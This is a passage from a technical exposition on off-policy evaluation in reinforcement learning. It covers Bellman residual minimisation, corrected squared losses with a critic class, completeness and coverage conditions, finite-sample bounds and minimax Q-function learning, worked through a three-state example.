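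The wrong estimate of 9/19 has a separate cause. In the second process the true Q-function depends on the version, so a class that ignores the version isn't realizable. The minimiser of $\mathcal{E}$ has zero Bellman error on the data if the class is realizable, but otherwise it can be considerably worse than the best function in the class. Maillard and colleagues show that when $\mu$ is the target policy's long-run state distribution, the minimiser's error is at most $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error any function in the class achieves. That factor is 3 at $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and 199 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is much weaker for long horizons.

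Fujimoto and colleagues made a different criticism in 2022. According to Lee and Yang's summary, they showed that one can reduce the Bellman error without improving the value estimates, because errors cancel and because many different functions satisfy the Bellman equation on the logged data when that data is finite or incomplete.

Cancellation is easy to produce. If a candidate adds 0.3 to the true Q-function at every pair in the running example, the look-ahead value rises by half as much, so the Bellman error is 0.15 everywhere and its mean square is 0.0225. A second candidate adds 0.15 at the two $x$ pairs and subtracts 0.15 at $u$ and $v$. Its Bellman errors are ±0.225, with a mean square of about 0.051. The second candidate has half the error in $J_f$ but more than twice the mean squared Bellman error. For offsets of equal size, the second pattern's squared Bellman error is larger by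 a factor of $((1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma))^2$, which is 9 here and nearly 40,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Deleting every record that starts in $u$ or $v$ makes the minimizer of the squared Bellman error non-unique. Setting $f(u)=f(v)=10$ and $f(x,a)=f(x,b)=5$ then gives zero Bellman error at every pair left in the log, but the estimate of $J(\pi)$ is ten times too high.

By the value-error identity, a small enough squared Bellman error guarantees an accurate value if coverage is good. In the first case, the bound holds and is nearly tight. A constant offset $c$ gives a Bellman error of $(1-\gamma)c$, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound cancels the $(1-\gamma)$. The bound based on the second moment $C_2$ is therefore $\sqrt{C_2}\,c\approx1.43c$, against a true error of $c$. In the second case, the target policy visits pairs that the data lack, so the coverage number is infinite and the bound gives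 no guarantee.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the candidate with the smaller squared Bellman error has the more accurate value. If two candidates have errors of 0.02 and 0.05, the second may be more accurate, as the example shows. Fujimoto and colleagues' criticism therefore holds when someone uses the squared Bellman error to choose between Q-functions from several algorithms, since that choice relies on the ranking. Lee and Yang report a related finding by Geist and colleagues on policy search, where the Bellman residual was often a poor proxy for performance unless the data distribution matched the occupancy of the optimal policy.

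## Squared Bellman error corrected by a second fitted function

The one-sample loss exceeds the squared Bellman error by the variance of the discounted next value, and an ordinary regression can estimate that variance from single transitions. It is the loss that remains after predicting the one-step target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ from $(s,a)$ as well as possible. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, turned this into an estimator. They fit a second function to the target, subtract its loss from the candidate's own loss, and minimise the difference. They also considered taking the missing second next state from a nearby state-action pair in the log, but that requires a definition of "nearby". (One could say that choosing a regression class amounts to such a definition.)

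### How the variance cancels

For two functions $g$ and $f$, let

$$L(g;f)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(g(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2\big]$$

be the loss of $g$ as a predictor of $f$'s one-step target, and let $\hat L(g;f)$ be its average over the log. The one-sample loss is $L(f;f)$. With a class $F$ of candidates and a critic class $G$ for the second function, the estimator is

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{g\in G}\,\big\{\hat L(f;f)-\hat L(g;f)\big\}.$$

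The inner problem is a maximisation only because $g$'s loss has a minus sign, so the maximising $g$ is the one that fits the targets best. If $F$ is finite, we can compute the targets for each candidate, regress them on $(s,a)$ over $G$, and subtract the regression's loss from the candidate's loss on the same targets. The candidate with the smallest difference is $\hat f$, and $J_{\hat f}$ is the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

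Like the one-sample loss, the loss of any $g$ splits into a squared distance from $Tf$ and a variance:

$$L(g;f)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(g-Tf)^2]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}f(s',\pi)\big].$$

The variance term is the same as in the one-sample loss because it comes from the target, which contains $f$ but not $g$. Subtracting leaves

$$L(f;f)-L(g;f)=\mathcal{E}(f)-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(g-Tf)^2].$$

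With the best $g$ in $G$, the difference equals the squared Bellman error $\mathcal{E}(f)$ minus the squared distance from $Tf$ to $G$. It equals $\mathcal{E}(f)$ if $G$ contains $Tf$, and is too small otherwise. Minimising over $F$ involves comparing all the candidates, so $G$ has to contain $Tf$ for every $f$ in $F$. When $G=F$, this condition is Bellman completeness.

In the three-state example, let $F$ and $G$ both contain all functions on the four pairs. The one-sample loss was 3/128 for the true Q-function and 3/152 for the biased minimiser, so minimising it selects the wrong function. The best second functions have losses of 3/128 and 6/361, respectively. Subtracting these losses gives a corrected loss of 0 for the true Q-function and 9/2888 for the biased function, which is its squared Bellman error.

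On a finite log, the best $g$ at each state-action pair is the average of the targets observed there. The estimator then returns the Q-function of the process whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies. If 8 of 10 records at $(x,a)$ lead to $u$, the estimate of $J(\pi)$ is $0.8\cdot\tfrac23\approx0.533$. For small processes, the method is therefore the same as counting transitions, and a second function class is useful only when counting is impossible.

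### The Fenchel-dual form

Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, reached the same objective from convex duality, as part of a method for learning policies. Any number $x$ satisfies

$$x^2=\max_{h}\,(2hx-h^2),$$

with the maximum at $h=x$. If $x$ is the Bellman error at each state-action pair, $h$ becomes a function and

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\max_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[2h(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)-h(s,a)^2\big].$$

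The next state now appears only in a term that is linear in the residual, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed $h$. Substituting $h=f-g$ turns the expression in brackets into $(f-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2-(g-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2$, so the two objectives agree on every record as well as on average.

After the substitution, the class of $h$ has to contain the Bellman error $f-Tf$ for every candidate $f$, whereas the class of $g$ had to contain $Tf$. Jiang and Xie note that it is easy to convert one into the other. If $G$ contains every $Tf$, then the differences $f-g$ with $f\in F$ and $g\in G$ include every Bellman error. Kang and Jang use a third version, in which the second function estimates only the expected next value, since $f(s,a)$ and the reward are already in the record. The choice may matter for a neural network because, near the solution, $h$ is close to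 zero while $g$ is as complicated as $Q^\pi$.

Dai and colleagues also multiply the subtracted loss by a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the biased one-sample loss, and $\eta=1$ gives the full correction. In a simulated swimming task with random transitions, an intermediate value worked best, which is plausible because an imperfectly fitted second function adds its own errors. If the second function is fitted exactly, the objective is $\mathcal{E}(f)$ plus $1-\eta$ times the variance term, so any $\eta$ below 1 leaves some bias however much data is logged. Their experiment measured the reward of a learned policy, so it gives little guidance on choosing $\eta$ to evaluate a fixed policy.

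The second fitted function removes the need for a second next state, but it turns the estimation into a min-max problem. With linear functions, this problem has a closed-form solution, which is the same as that of a classical method called LSTDQ. With neural networks, the objective is generally not convex in the candidate's parameters. Dai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point if it solves the inner regression exactly at each step, but a stationary point need not be the global minimum.

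### Why a larger class can be worse

Suppose that $F$ and $G$ both consist of the two functions $Q^\pi$ and $Q^\pi+1$. This class is realizable because it contains $Q^\pi$. Applying $T$ to $Q^\pi+1$ gives $Q^\pi+\tfrac12$, which is outside the class, halfway between its two members. The squared Bellman error of $Q^\pi+1$ is 1/4, and the squared distance from $Q^\pi+\tfrac12$ to the nearest function in $G$ is also 1/4. The corrected loss of $Q^\pi+1$ is therefore zero, the same as for $Q^\pi$. Even with unlimited data, the estimator can't distinguish a value of 0.5 from a value of 1.5.

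A larger discount factor doesn't help. At $\gamma=0.9$ the look-ahead is $Q^\pi+0.9$, which is much closer to the wrong function than to the right one, and the wrong function's corrected loss is again zero.

With $Q^\pi$ as the only candidate, the estimator would have returned the correct value. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that enlarging a class can break completeness but never realizability. Each new candidate $f$ requires the critic class to contain $Tf$. If the critic class is $F$ itself, $Tf$ becomes a candidate too, so $F$ must also contain $T(Tf)$. Repairing the example this way means adding $Q^\pi+\tfrac12$, then $Q^\pi+\tfrac14$, and so on without end.

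A separate critic class makes the repair simple. With $F$ as before and $G=\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+\tfrac12\}$, the corrected loss of the wrong candidate is 1/4, as it should be. Completeness requires $G$ to contain $Tf$ for every $f\in F$, so adding candidates to $F$ can break it, but enlarging $G$ while $F$ stays fixed cannot.

$G$ can also be too large. If no state-action pair occurs twice in the log and $G$ contains all functions, then some $g$ fits every target exactly. Its loss is zero, so the estimator subtracts nothing and reduces to the biased one-sample loss. The critic class $G$ therefore has to be large enough to contain every $Tf$ but small enough to avoid overfitting the $n$ records. Held-out data help with this kind of choice in supervised learning, but here the regression target changes with the candidate $f$, so one would have to check the fit for every $f$ the minimisation might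 select.

Jiang and Xie describe a case where suitable classes always exist. Suppose we know that the true process belongs to a finite set $M$ of candidate processes. Let $F$ contain the target policy's Q-function in each of them, and let $G$ contain the result of applying each process's Bellman operator to each function in $F$. Both requirements then hold, and $\log|G|$ is at most $2\log|M|$, which is a modest increase statistically. However, knowing $M$ requires strong prior knowledge about the dynamics.

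The method also doesn't need exact completeness. Jiang and Xie cite 2023 work by Zanette that allows an approximation error proportional to the candidate's own Bellman error. For example, if the squared distance from $Tf$ to $G$ is at most half of $\mathcal{E}(f)$, then the corrected loss is at least half of $\mathcal{E}(f)$, so a candidate with a large Bellman error still has a large loss. In the two-function example the proportion was exactly 1, so the corrected loss was zero.

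### The finite-sample guarantee

Suppose the log contains $n$ independent transitions, $F$ and $G$ are finite, and all their functions take values between 0 and $V_{\max}$. Write $y$ for the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$. The contribution of one record to the objective is

$$(f-y)^2-(g-y)^2=(f-g)(f+g-2y).$$

The last factor is at most $2V_{\max}$ in size, so the variance of this contribution is at most $4V_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-g)^2]$. The objective is therefore less noisy the closer $f$ and $g$ are to each other. Let

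$$\epsilon_n=\frac{V_{\max}^2\log(|F||G|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that accounts for variance, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average over the log is within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon_n\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-g)^2]}+\epsilon_n$ of its mean for all pairs $f,g$ at once. The rest of the argument compares $\hat f$ with $Q^\pi$.

Since $TQ^\pi=Q^\pi$, the mean of the objective at $f=Q^\pi$ is $-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(g-Q^\pi)^2]$ for any $g$. A function $g$ far from $Q^\pi$ has noisier contributions but also a much more negative mean, so the corrected loss of $Q^\pi$ on the log is at most of order $\epsilon_n$. By realizability, $Q^\pi$ is one of the candidates, so the corrected loss of the minimiser $\hat f$ is no larger than that of $Q^\pi$.

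Completeness enters next. Because $T\hat f$ is in $G$, the corrected loss of $\hat f$ is at least the value of the objective at $g=T\hat f$. The mean of that value is $\mathcal{E}(\hat f)$, and its deviation from the mean is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_n\mathcal{E}(\hat f)}+\epsilon_n$. If $\mathcal{E}(\hat f)$ were much larger than $\epsilon_n$, the corrected loss would be too, which contradicts the previous step. Hence, with $G=F$ and up to a constant factor,

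$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}^2\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Nothing so far involves the target policy's occupancy. Coverage enters only when we convert the squared Bellman error on the data into an error in the value. The value-error identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$|J_{\hat f}-J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(\hat f)}\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

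where $C$ can be $C_\infty$ or $C_2$. Jiang and Xie state this bound with $C_\infty$. Halving the value error takes four times as many records, compared with sixteen in the bound of Maillard and colleagues for Baird's two-sample estimator. At $f=g=Q^\pi$ the contribution of every record is exactly zero, whereas Baird's product of residuals fluctuates even at the true Q-function, and this difference is what makes the faster rate easy to prove.

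The dependence on the horizon is polynomial, unlike that of trajectory weighting. Since $V_{\max}$ itself contains a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100 if $C$ and the classes stay the same.

The original theorem, by Antos and colleagues, has a slower rate but applies to more general data. It assumes one long trajectory of the behaviour policy in which distant parts are nearly independent, and its bound on the squared Bellman error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. They suspected that the slow rate was an artefact of the proof. Chen and Jiang later obtained the $1/n$ rate for independent records and finite classes. They studied how to find the best policy, which requires the data to cover every distribution that some policy can generate, whereas for evaluation it is enough to cover the target policy.

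Antos and colleagues also allow for classes that violate the assumptions. Besides the statistical error, their bound contains the smallest squared Bellman error in $F$ and the largest squared distance from any $Tf$ to the critic class. For the class $\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+1\}$ these terms are 0 and 1/4. The wrong candidate, $Q^\pi+1$, has a squared Bellman error of exactly 1/4, so the bound can't be improved for this class.

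### Coverage relative to the function class

The numbers $C_\infty$ and $C_2$ protect against every conceivable Bellman error, but $\hat f$ belongs to $F$, so only the Bellman errors of functions in $F$ matter. Write $e_f=f-Tf$. Jiang and Xie define two sharper coefficients,

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}=\max_{f\in F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e_f^2]},\qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}=\max_{f\in F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e_f^2]},$$

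and either can replace $C$ in the bound. The square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the square, so $C^{\mathrm{avg}}\le C^{\mathrm{sq}}\le C_\infty$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $C^{\mathrm{avg}}\le C_2$ as well. If $F$ contains all functions, then every function is the Bellman error of some candidate, and the coefficients reach their limits: $C^{\mathrm{sq}}=C_\infty$ and $C^{\mathrm{avg}}=C_2$. In the running example these are 8/3 and 37/18.

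For linear functions the coefficients have explicit bounds. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a vector of $d$ features and $F$ the class of their linear combinations. If $F$ is complete, then every Bellman error is also linear in $\phi$. Let $\Sigma_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]$ and $\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top]$, and write $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Then

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}\le\lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma_D^{-1}\Sigma_\pi\big),\qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}\le\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

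The bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ is finite if the data vary in every feature direction that the target policy uses, even if the policy visits state-action pairs that the log lacks. For $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$, the data need to cover only the direction of the average feature vector under the target policy. This weaker coverage is enough to estimate $J(\pi)$ accurately but not $Q^\pi$. Jiang and Xie note that for $\hat f$ to be close to $Q^\pi$ across some distribution of states and actions, the data have to cover the occupancy that starts from that distribution, in the sense of $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$.

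Here is how far the two kinds of coverage can diverge in the running example. Suppose we know in advance that $a$ is worth 1/4 more than $b$ in state $x$ and that $u$ is worth 1 more than $v$, but we don't know the overall levels. Let $F$ be all functions with those two gaps. The class is complete, because a gap of 1 between $u$ and $v$ produces a gap of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac14$ between the actions, and $u$ and $v$ lead to the same state and differ only in their reward. Every Bellman error then has one value on both $x$ pairs and another on $u$ and $v$. The target policy splits its time 2/3 to 1/3 between these groups and the data split evenly, so $C^{\mathrm{sq}}=\tfrac43$ and

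$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{(2/3)^2}{1/2}+\frac{(1/3)^2}{1/2}=\frac{10}{9}.$$

Both stay the same if the behaviour policy always takes $b$. The log then has no record of $(x,a)$ and $C_\infty$ is infinite, but the guarantee still holds because the class supplies the missing information about $a$. If the assumed gap between $a$ and $b$ were wrong, the error could not be detected from that log. A small class-dependent coefficient can therefore result from either good data or a class whose assumptions make up for bad data.

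### How loose the bound is

Take the biased minimiser of the one-sample loss again, with $f(x,a)=\tfrac{9}{19}$, $f(u)=\tfrac{22}{19}$ and $f(v)=\tfrac{6}{19}$. Its value is off by $\tfrac1{38}\approx0.026$. The coverage bound with $C_2$ gives

$$2\sqrt{\frac{37}{18}\cdot\frac{9}{2888}}\approx0.160,$$

about six times the actual error. We can trace the loss of precision by weakening the exact identity one step at a time, multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)=2$ throughout:

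| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean Bellman error under $d^\pi$, in absolute value (the actual error) | 0.026 |
| Mean absolute Bellman error under $d^\pi$ | 0.053 |
| Root mean squared Bellman error under $d^\pi$ | 0.091 |
| Root mean squared Bellman error on the data, times $\sqrt{C_\infty}$ | 0.182 |
| Root mean squared Bellman error on the data, times $\sqrt{C_2}$ | 0.160 |

Taking absolute values loosens the bound by a factor of 2, because the Bellman errors at $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs and partly cancel. Squaring loosens it by a factor of $\sqrt3$, because the errors occur in only a third of the target policy's discounted time. Changing distributions with $C_\infty$ loosens it by another factor of 2, because the largest occupancy ratio, 8/3, is at $(x,a)$, where this function has no Bellman error. Its errors are at $u$ and $v$, where the ratio is below 1.

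The bound with $C_2$ goes directly from the first row to the last and has the same weakness. It would be exact only for a Bellman error proportional to the occupancy ratio $w^\pi$, and $(x,a)$ alone contributes 86% of $C_2$. If the candidates were only the weighted averages of $Q^\pi$ and this biased function, every Bellman error would have the same shape, $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ would be 1/18 instead of 37/18, and the bound would equal the actual error. In practice, the shape of the errors is unknown in advance, so some slack is hard to avoid. Jiang and Xie also observe that the Cauchy–Schwarz step can be surprisingly loose.

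### Soft and distributional versions

The guarantee above assumes an exact solution to the min-max problem. Kang and Jang analyse the output of stochastic gradient descent-ascent, which takes small steps that lower the objective in the candidate's parameters and raise it in the second function's. They study the soft Bellman operator, which replaces the average over the target policy's actions with a smoothed maximum, so their application is learning a policy. For $n$ independent transitions and $T$ steps (here $T$ is a count, not the Bellman operator), they prove that the expected objective exceeds its minimum by at most order $1/n+1/T$. The data may also come from one stationary trajectory, but the bound then includes a factor that measures how correlated the trajectory's gradients are.

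Their comparison with earlier bounds includes analyses by Duan and colleagues from 2021 and Hu and colleagues from 2025. The rates below are for the squared Bellman error or a closely related objective, up to logarithmic factors:

| Analysis | Functions | Data and main assumptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | linear | simulator, two next states | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Dai and colleagues | general | one mixing trajectory | $n^{-1/2}$ |
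| Chen and Jiang | finite | independent records, completeness | $n^{-1}$ |
| Duan and colleagues | general | independent records, completeness | $n^{-1/2}$, or $n^{-1}$ for finite or linear classes |
| Hu and colleagues | linear | independent records, modified completeness, feature coverage | $n^{-1}$ |
| Kang and Jang | general | independent records or one stationary trajectory, conditions on the loss surface | $n^{-1}$ |

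Only the last row applies to the output of a practical algorithm. Its main condition on the loss surface is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the gap between the loss and its optimal value. This rules out bad local minima without requiring convexity. Kang and Jang rely on earlier results that establish the inequality for very wide neural networks near their initial parameters, and they say that networks of practical size need further study. Completeness also still matters. If the second function can't represent the expected next value of some candidate, the guarantee for the squared Bellman error gets worse by $\gamma^2$ times the largest such squared approximation error.

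An experiment tested the rate on a process with 5 states and 3 actions, using small networks and between 100 and 6,400 transitions. The squared Bellman error fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/n$, both for independent records and for a single trajectory. The observed error multiplied by $n$ was about 0.41, whereas the theorem's constant, computed with the worst values measured during training, was about $3\times10^{12}$. The experiment therefore supports the rate, but the bound is far too loose to use for choosing a sample size.

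Hong, Qi and Wong (2024), in *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization*, extend the approach from the expected return to its whole distribution, which matters when a policy with a good average carries a serious risk of a bad outcome. A candidate assigns a distribution of returns to each state-action pair. The corresponding Bellman operator draws a next state and action, draws a return from the candidate's distribution there, discounts it and adds the reward. In place of a squared difference, they use the energy distance between two distributions,

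$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of $X$ and $Y$. Their estimator minimises the average of this distance, over the logged pairs, between the candidate and its one-step look-ahead. They prove that a small average distance implies a small average error in the return distributions, provided that the probability of reaching any pair in one step under the target policy is at most a fixed multiple of that pair's share of the data. In the running example that multiple is 4, because $u$ and $v$ always lead to $(x,a)$, which makes up a quarter of the records.

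Their finite-sample bound requires realizability but not completeness, because they restrict the method to finite processes, where they estimate the transitions by counting, and to continuous processes with deterministic transitions. In the finite case, counting gives the look-ahead of any candidate directly, as if the critic class contained all functions. In the deterministic case, a single next state is enough to compute the look-ahead.

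## Learning the value function against a class of weights

Squaring the Bellman error stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, but it introduces bias because the log has only one next state for each transition, and removing that bias required a completeness assumption. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2020) introduces an estimator, minimax Q-function learning, that averages a candidate's unsquared Bellman errors under many weightings of the log. It selects the candidate whose largest weighted average, in absolute value, is smallest.

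### From the value-error identity to an objective

The value-error identity expresses the error of $J_f$ as an average Bellman error under the target policy's occupancy. Multiplying by the occupancy ratio $w^\pi$ turns this into an average over the data:

$$J_f-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,(f-Tf)(s,a)\big].$$

If we knew $w^\pi$, we could estimate the right-hand side and look for an $f$ that makes it zero. We don't, but suppose it belongs to some class $W$ of weight functions. The error is then at most the largest value that any weight in the class produces,

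$$|J_f-J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{w\in W}|L(w,f)|,\qquad L(w,f)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big].$$

The estimator replaces $L$ by its average $\hat L$ over the log, computes

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{w\in W}|\hat L(w,f)|,$$

and returns $J_{\hat f}$. The weights are the critic class here. With unlimited data, extra weights can never rule out the true Q-function, because its Bellman error is zero everywhere and so is every weighted average of it.

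The definition of $L$ contains the observed next state where the identity had $Tf$, and this substitution is now harmless. Given the state and action, the residual $f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)$ has the Bellman error as its mean, and $w(s,a)$ is a fixed number. The noise from the next state therefore averages out. For the true Q-function at $(x,a)$ in the three-state example, the residual averages 0, as it should, although its square averages 3/64. (In their paper Uehara and colleagues minimise $L^2$, which is easier to optimise. That square is outside the expectation, so it doesn't bring the variance back.)

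Take the function that minimised the one-sample loss, with $f(x,a)=\tfrac{9}{19}$, $f(u)=\tfrac{22}{19}$ and $f(v)=\tfrac{6}{19}$. Its Bellman errors are −3/38 at $u$, +3/38 at $v$ and zero at both $x$ pairs. With constant weights the average is exactly 0, so a class containing only the constant weight can't tell this function from the true one. The true ratio is 1 at $u$ and 1/3 at $v$, which gives

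$$L(w^\pi,f)=\tfrac14\Big(-\tfrac{3}{38}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{3}{38}\Big)=-\tfrac{1}{76}.$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma=\tfrac12$ gives −1/38, the whole value error.

The class $\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+1\}$ gives the opposite result. The corrected squared loss was zero for both members because the class isn't Bellman complete. But the Bellman error of $Q^\pi+1$ is 1/2 everywhere, so even the constant weight is enough to reject it. A candidate is easy to reject when some available weight makes the weighted average of its Bellman errors far from zero, and the critic no longer has to represent $Tf$.

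### The guarantee

Suppose $F$ and $W$ are finite, $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, $W$ contains $w^\pi$, and the log holds $n$ independent transitions. Let $\|W\|_\infty$ be the largest absolute value that any weight in $W$ takes. The proof has three steps.

1. The residual of any candidate lies between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, so each record contributes at most $V_{\max}\|W\|_\infty$ in size to $\hat L$. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all $|F||W|$ combinations at once, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $\hat L(w,f)$ is within
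$$\epsilon=V_{\max}\|W\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|F||W|/\delta)}{n}}$$
of $L(w,f)$.
2. Since $L(w,Q^\pi)=0$ for every weight, the empirical objective at $Q^\pi$ is at most $\epsilon$. The minimiser $\hat f$ does at least as well, so its empirical objective is at most $\epsilon$ and $|L(w,\hat f)|\le2\epsilon$ for every $w$ in $W$.
3. One of those weights is $w^\pi$, and $L(w^\pi,\hat f)$ is $1-\gamma$ times the value error.

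Hence

$$|J_{\hat f}-J(\pi)|\le\frac{2V_{\max}\|W\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|F||W|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The analysis requires an assumption about $w^\pi$ instead of completeness. This ratio depends on the data as well as the process, so a new log of the same process has a different one. If the log misses something the target policy visits, $w^\pi$ doesn't exist.

The assumption is weaker than it looks. Because $L$ is linear in $w$, the largest $|L(w,f)|$ over all weighted averages of members of $W$ is already attained at a member. It is therefore enough that $w^\pi$ lies in the convex hull of $W$. In the example, let $W$ consist of four functions, one for each pair, each equal to 4 at its own pair and 0 elsewhere. None of them resembles the true ratio, but averaging them with the occupancies 2/3, 0, 1/4 and 1/12 as coefficients gives exactly 8/3, 0, 1 and 1/3. (Weights other than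 the true ratio can suffice too, notably with linear features.)

With these four weights and all functions as candidates, the objective reaches zero only if the Bellman equation holds at each pair in the process with the observed transition frequencies. The estimator is then the same as counting. Uehara and colleagues prove that its asymptotic variance in finite processes is the smallest possible. On the scale of $J(\pi)$, that variance is

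$$\frac{1}{n(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)^2\big(r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

which is $1/(3n)$ in the example. About 130 transitions give a standard error of 0.05. Per-decision importance sampling needed around 160 whole trajectories.

### Where coverage hides

This estimator does not work on every log, even though its bound contains no coverage coefficient, because $\|W\|_\infty$ is at least the largest occupancy ratio $C_\infty$ whenever $w^\pi$ is in $W$. Jiang and Xie make this point and add that $\|W\|_\infty$ will usually be larger, since a class built without knowing $w^\pi$ contains weights that are bigger than necessary. The four weights above have a size of 4, while the true maximum ratio is 8/3. In a process with $10^{12}$ equally frequent pairs, the corresponding weights would have a size of $10^{12}$, so counting fails here for the same reason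 as before.

The dependence also looks worse than it was for the squared objective, whose bound grew with $\sqrt{C_\infty}$ and not with $C_\infty$. Most of that difference comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the largest possible contribution of a record. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, here at most $V_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$. A true occupancy ratio is non-negative and has mean 1 under the data, and we can require the same of every weight in the class. The second moment of such a weight is at most its maximum, so the leading term of the bound becomes

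$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\|W\|_\infty\log(|F||W|/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to a constant. The maximum itself survives only in a second term that shrinks like $1/n$.

The bound improves further if we keep the second moment instead of replacing it by the maximum. In the earlier case of a small, badly covered region, the maximum ratio is 100 and the second moment is about 2. If no weight function in $W$ has a larger maximum or second moment, the factor in the leading term falls from $\sqrt{100}=10$ to $\sqrt2\approx1.4$. The second term still contains the 100. To reduce that term, Jiang and Xie suggest median-of-means estimators, which are less sensitive to rare large values.

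The constants remain pessimistic. With two candidates ($Q^\pi$ and the biased function) and two weights (1 and $w^\pi$), the Hoeffding bound requires about 1.8 million transitions to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Bernstein's inequality reduces this to roughly 530,000, while counting achieves the same accuracy with about 500. Most of the remaining gap comes from bounding every residual by $V_{\max}=2$, although the residuals of the true Q-function never exceed 3/8.

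### Very rich classes and kernel critics

One could try to avoid choosing $W$ by allowing every weight with a bounded second moment. Let $W$ contain all functions with $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]\le C_2$, where $C_2$ is the second moment of the true ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst weight is proportional to the Bellman error itself, and

$$\max_{w\in W}|L(w,f)|=\sqrt{C_2\,\mathcal{E}(f)}.$$

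This is the squared Bellman error again, with the coverage bound included. For the biased function, dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.160, as before. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is therefore loose because its bound must hold for every weight of a given size, when only one of them matters.

The double-sampling problem also returns. If no pair occurs twice in the log, a weight from this class can take any values at the $n$ records. The weight that maximizes the empirical objective is then proportional to the observed residuals, including their noise, and the objective becomes a multiple of the square root of the biased one-sample loss. Uehara and colleagues attribute the difficulty of estimating the squared Bellman error to a critic class so rich that it needs an impractical amount of data. An objective without a square avoids the double-sampling problem only if $W$ is small enough that its members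 can't fit the noise.

Kernel critics lie between a short list of weights and the class of all weights. A kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two state-action pairs and defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with its own inner product and norm. Evaluating $w$ at $(s,a)$ is the same as taking its inner product with the function $K(\cdot,(s,a))$. Writing $\delta_f$ for the residual, we get

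$$L(w,f)=\big\langle w,\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_f\,K(\cdot,(s,a))]\big\rangle.$$

Among functions of norm at most 1, the maximiser points in the direction of the second argument, and the maximum is that argument's norm. Squaring the norm gives the closed form

$$\max_{\|w\|_K\le1}L(w,f)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_f\,\tilde\delta_f\,K\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)\big],$$

where the tilde marks a second, independent record. On the log this is an average of $\delta_i\delta_jK_{ij}$ over pairs of records. The inner maximisation has disappeared, and ordinary gradient descent on $f$ is enough. With neural networks as weights there is no such shortcut, and the min-max problem can be hard to train.

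Like Baird's formula, this one multiplies two residuals with independent noise, but Baird's requires two next states from the same state-action pair, while the kernel accepts two records from similar pairs. If $K$ is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise, only repeated visits contribute, apart from the terms that multiply a record's residual by itself. A wider kernel uses more combinations of records but assumes a smoother ratio. The error bound multiplies the square root of the closed form by the norm of $w^\pi$, which is where coverage now enters. This norm is large if the ratio changes abruptly between similar pairs, and it is undefined if the ratio lies outside the space.

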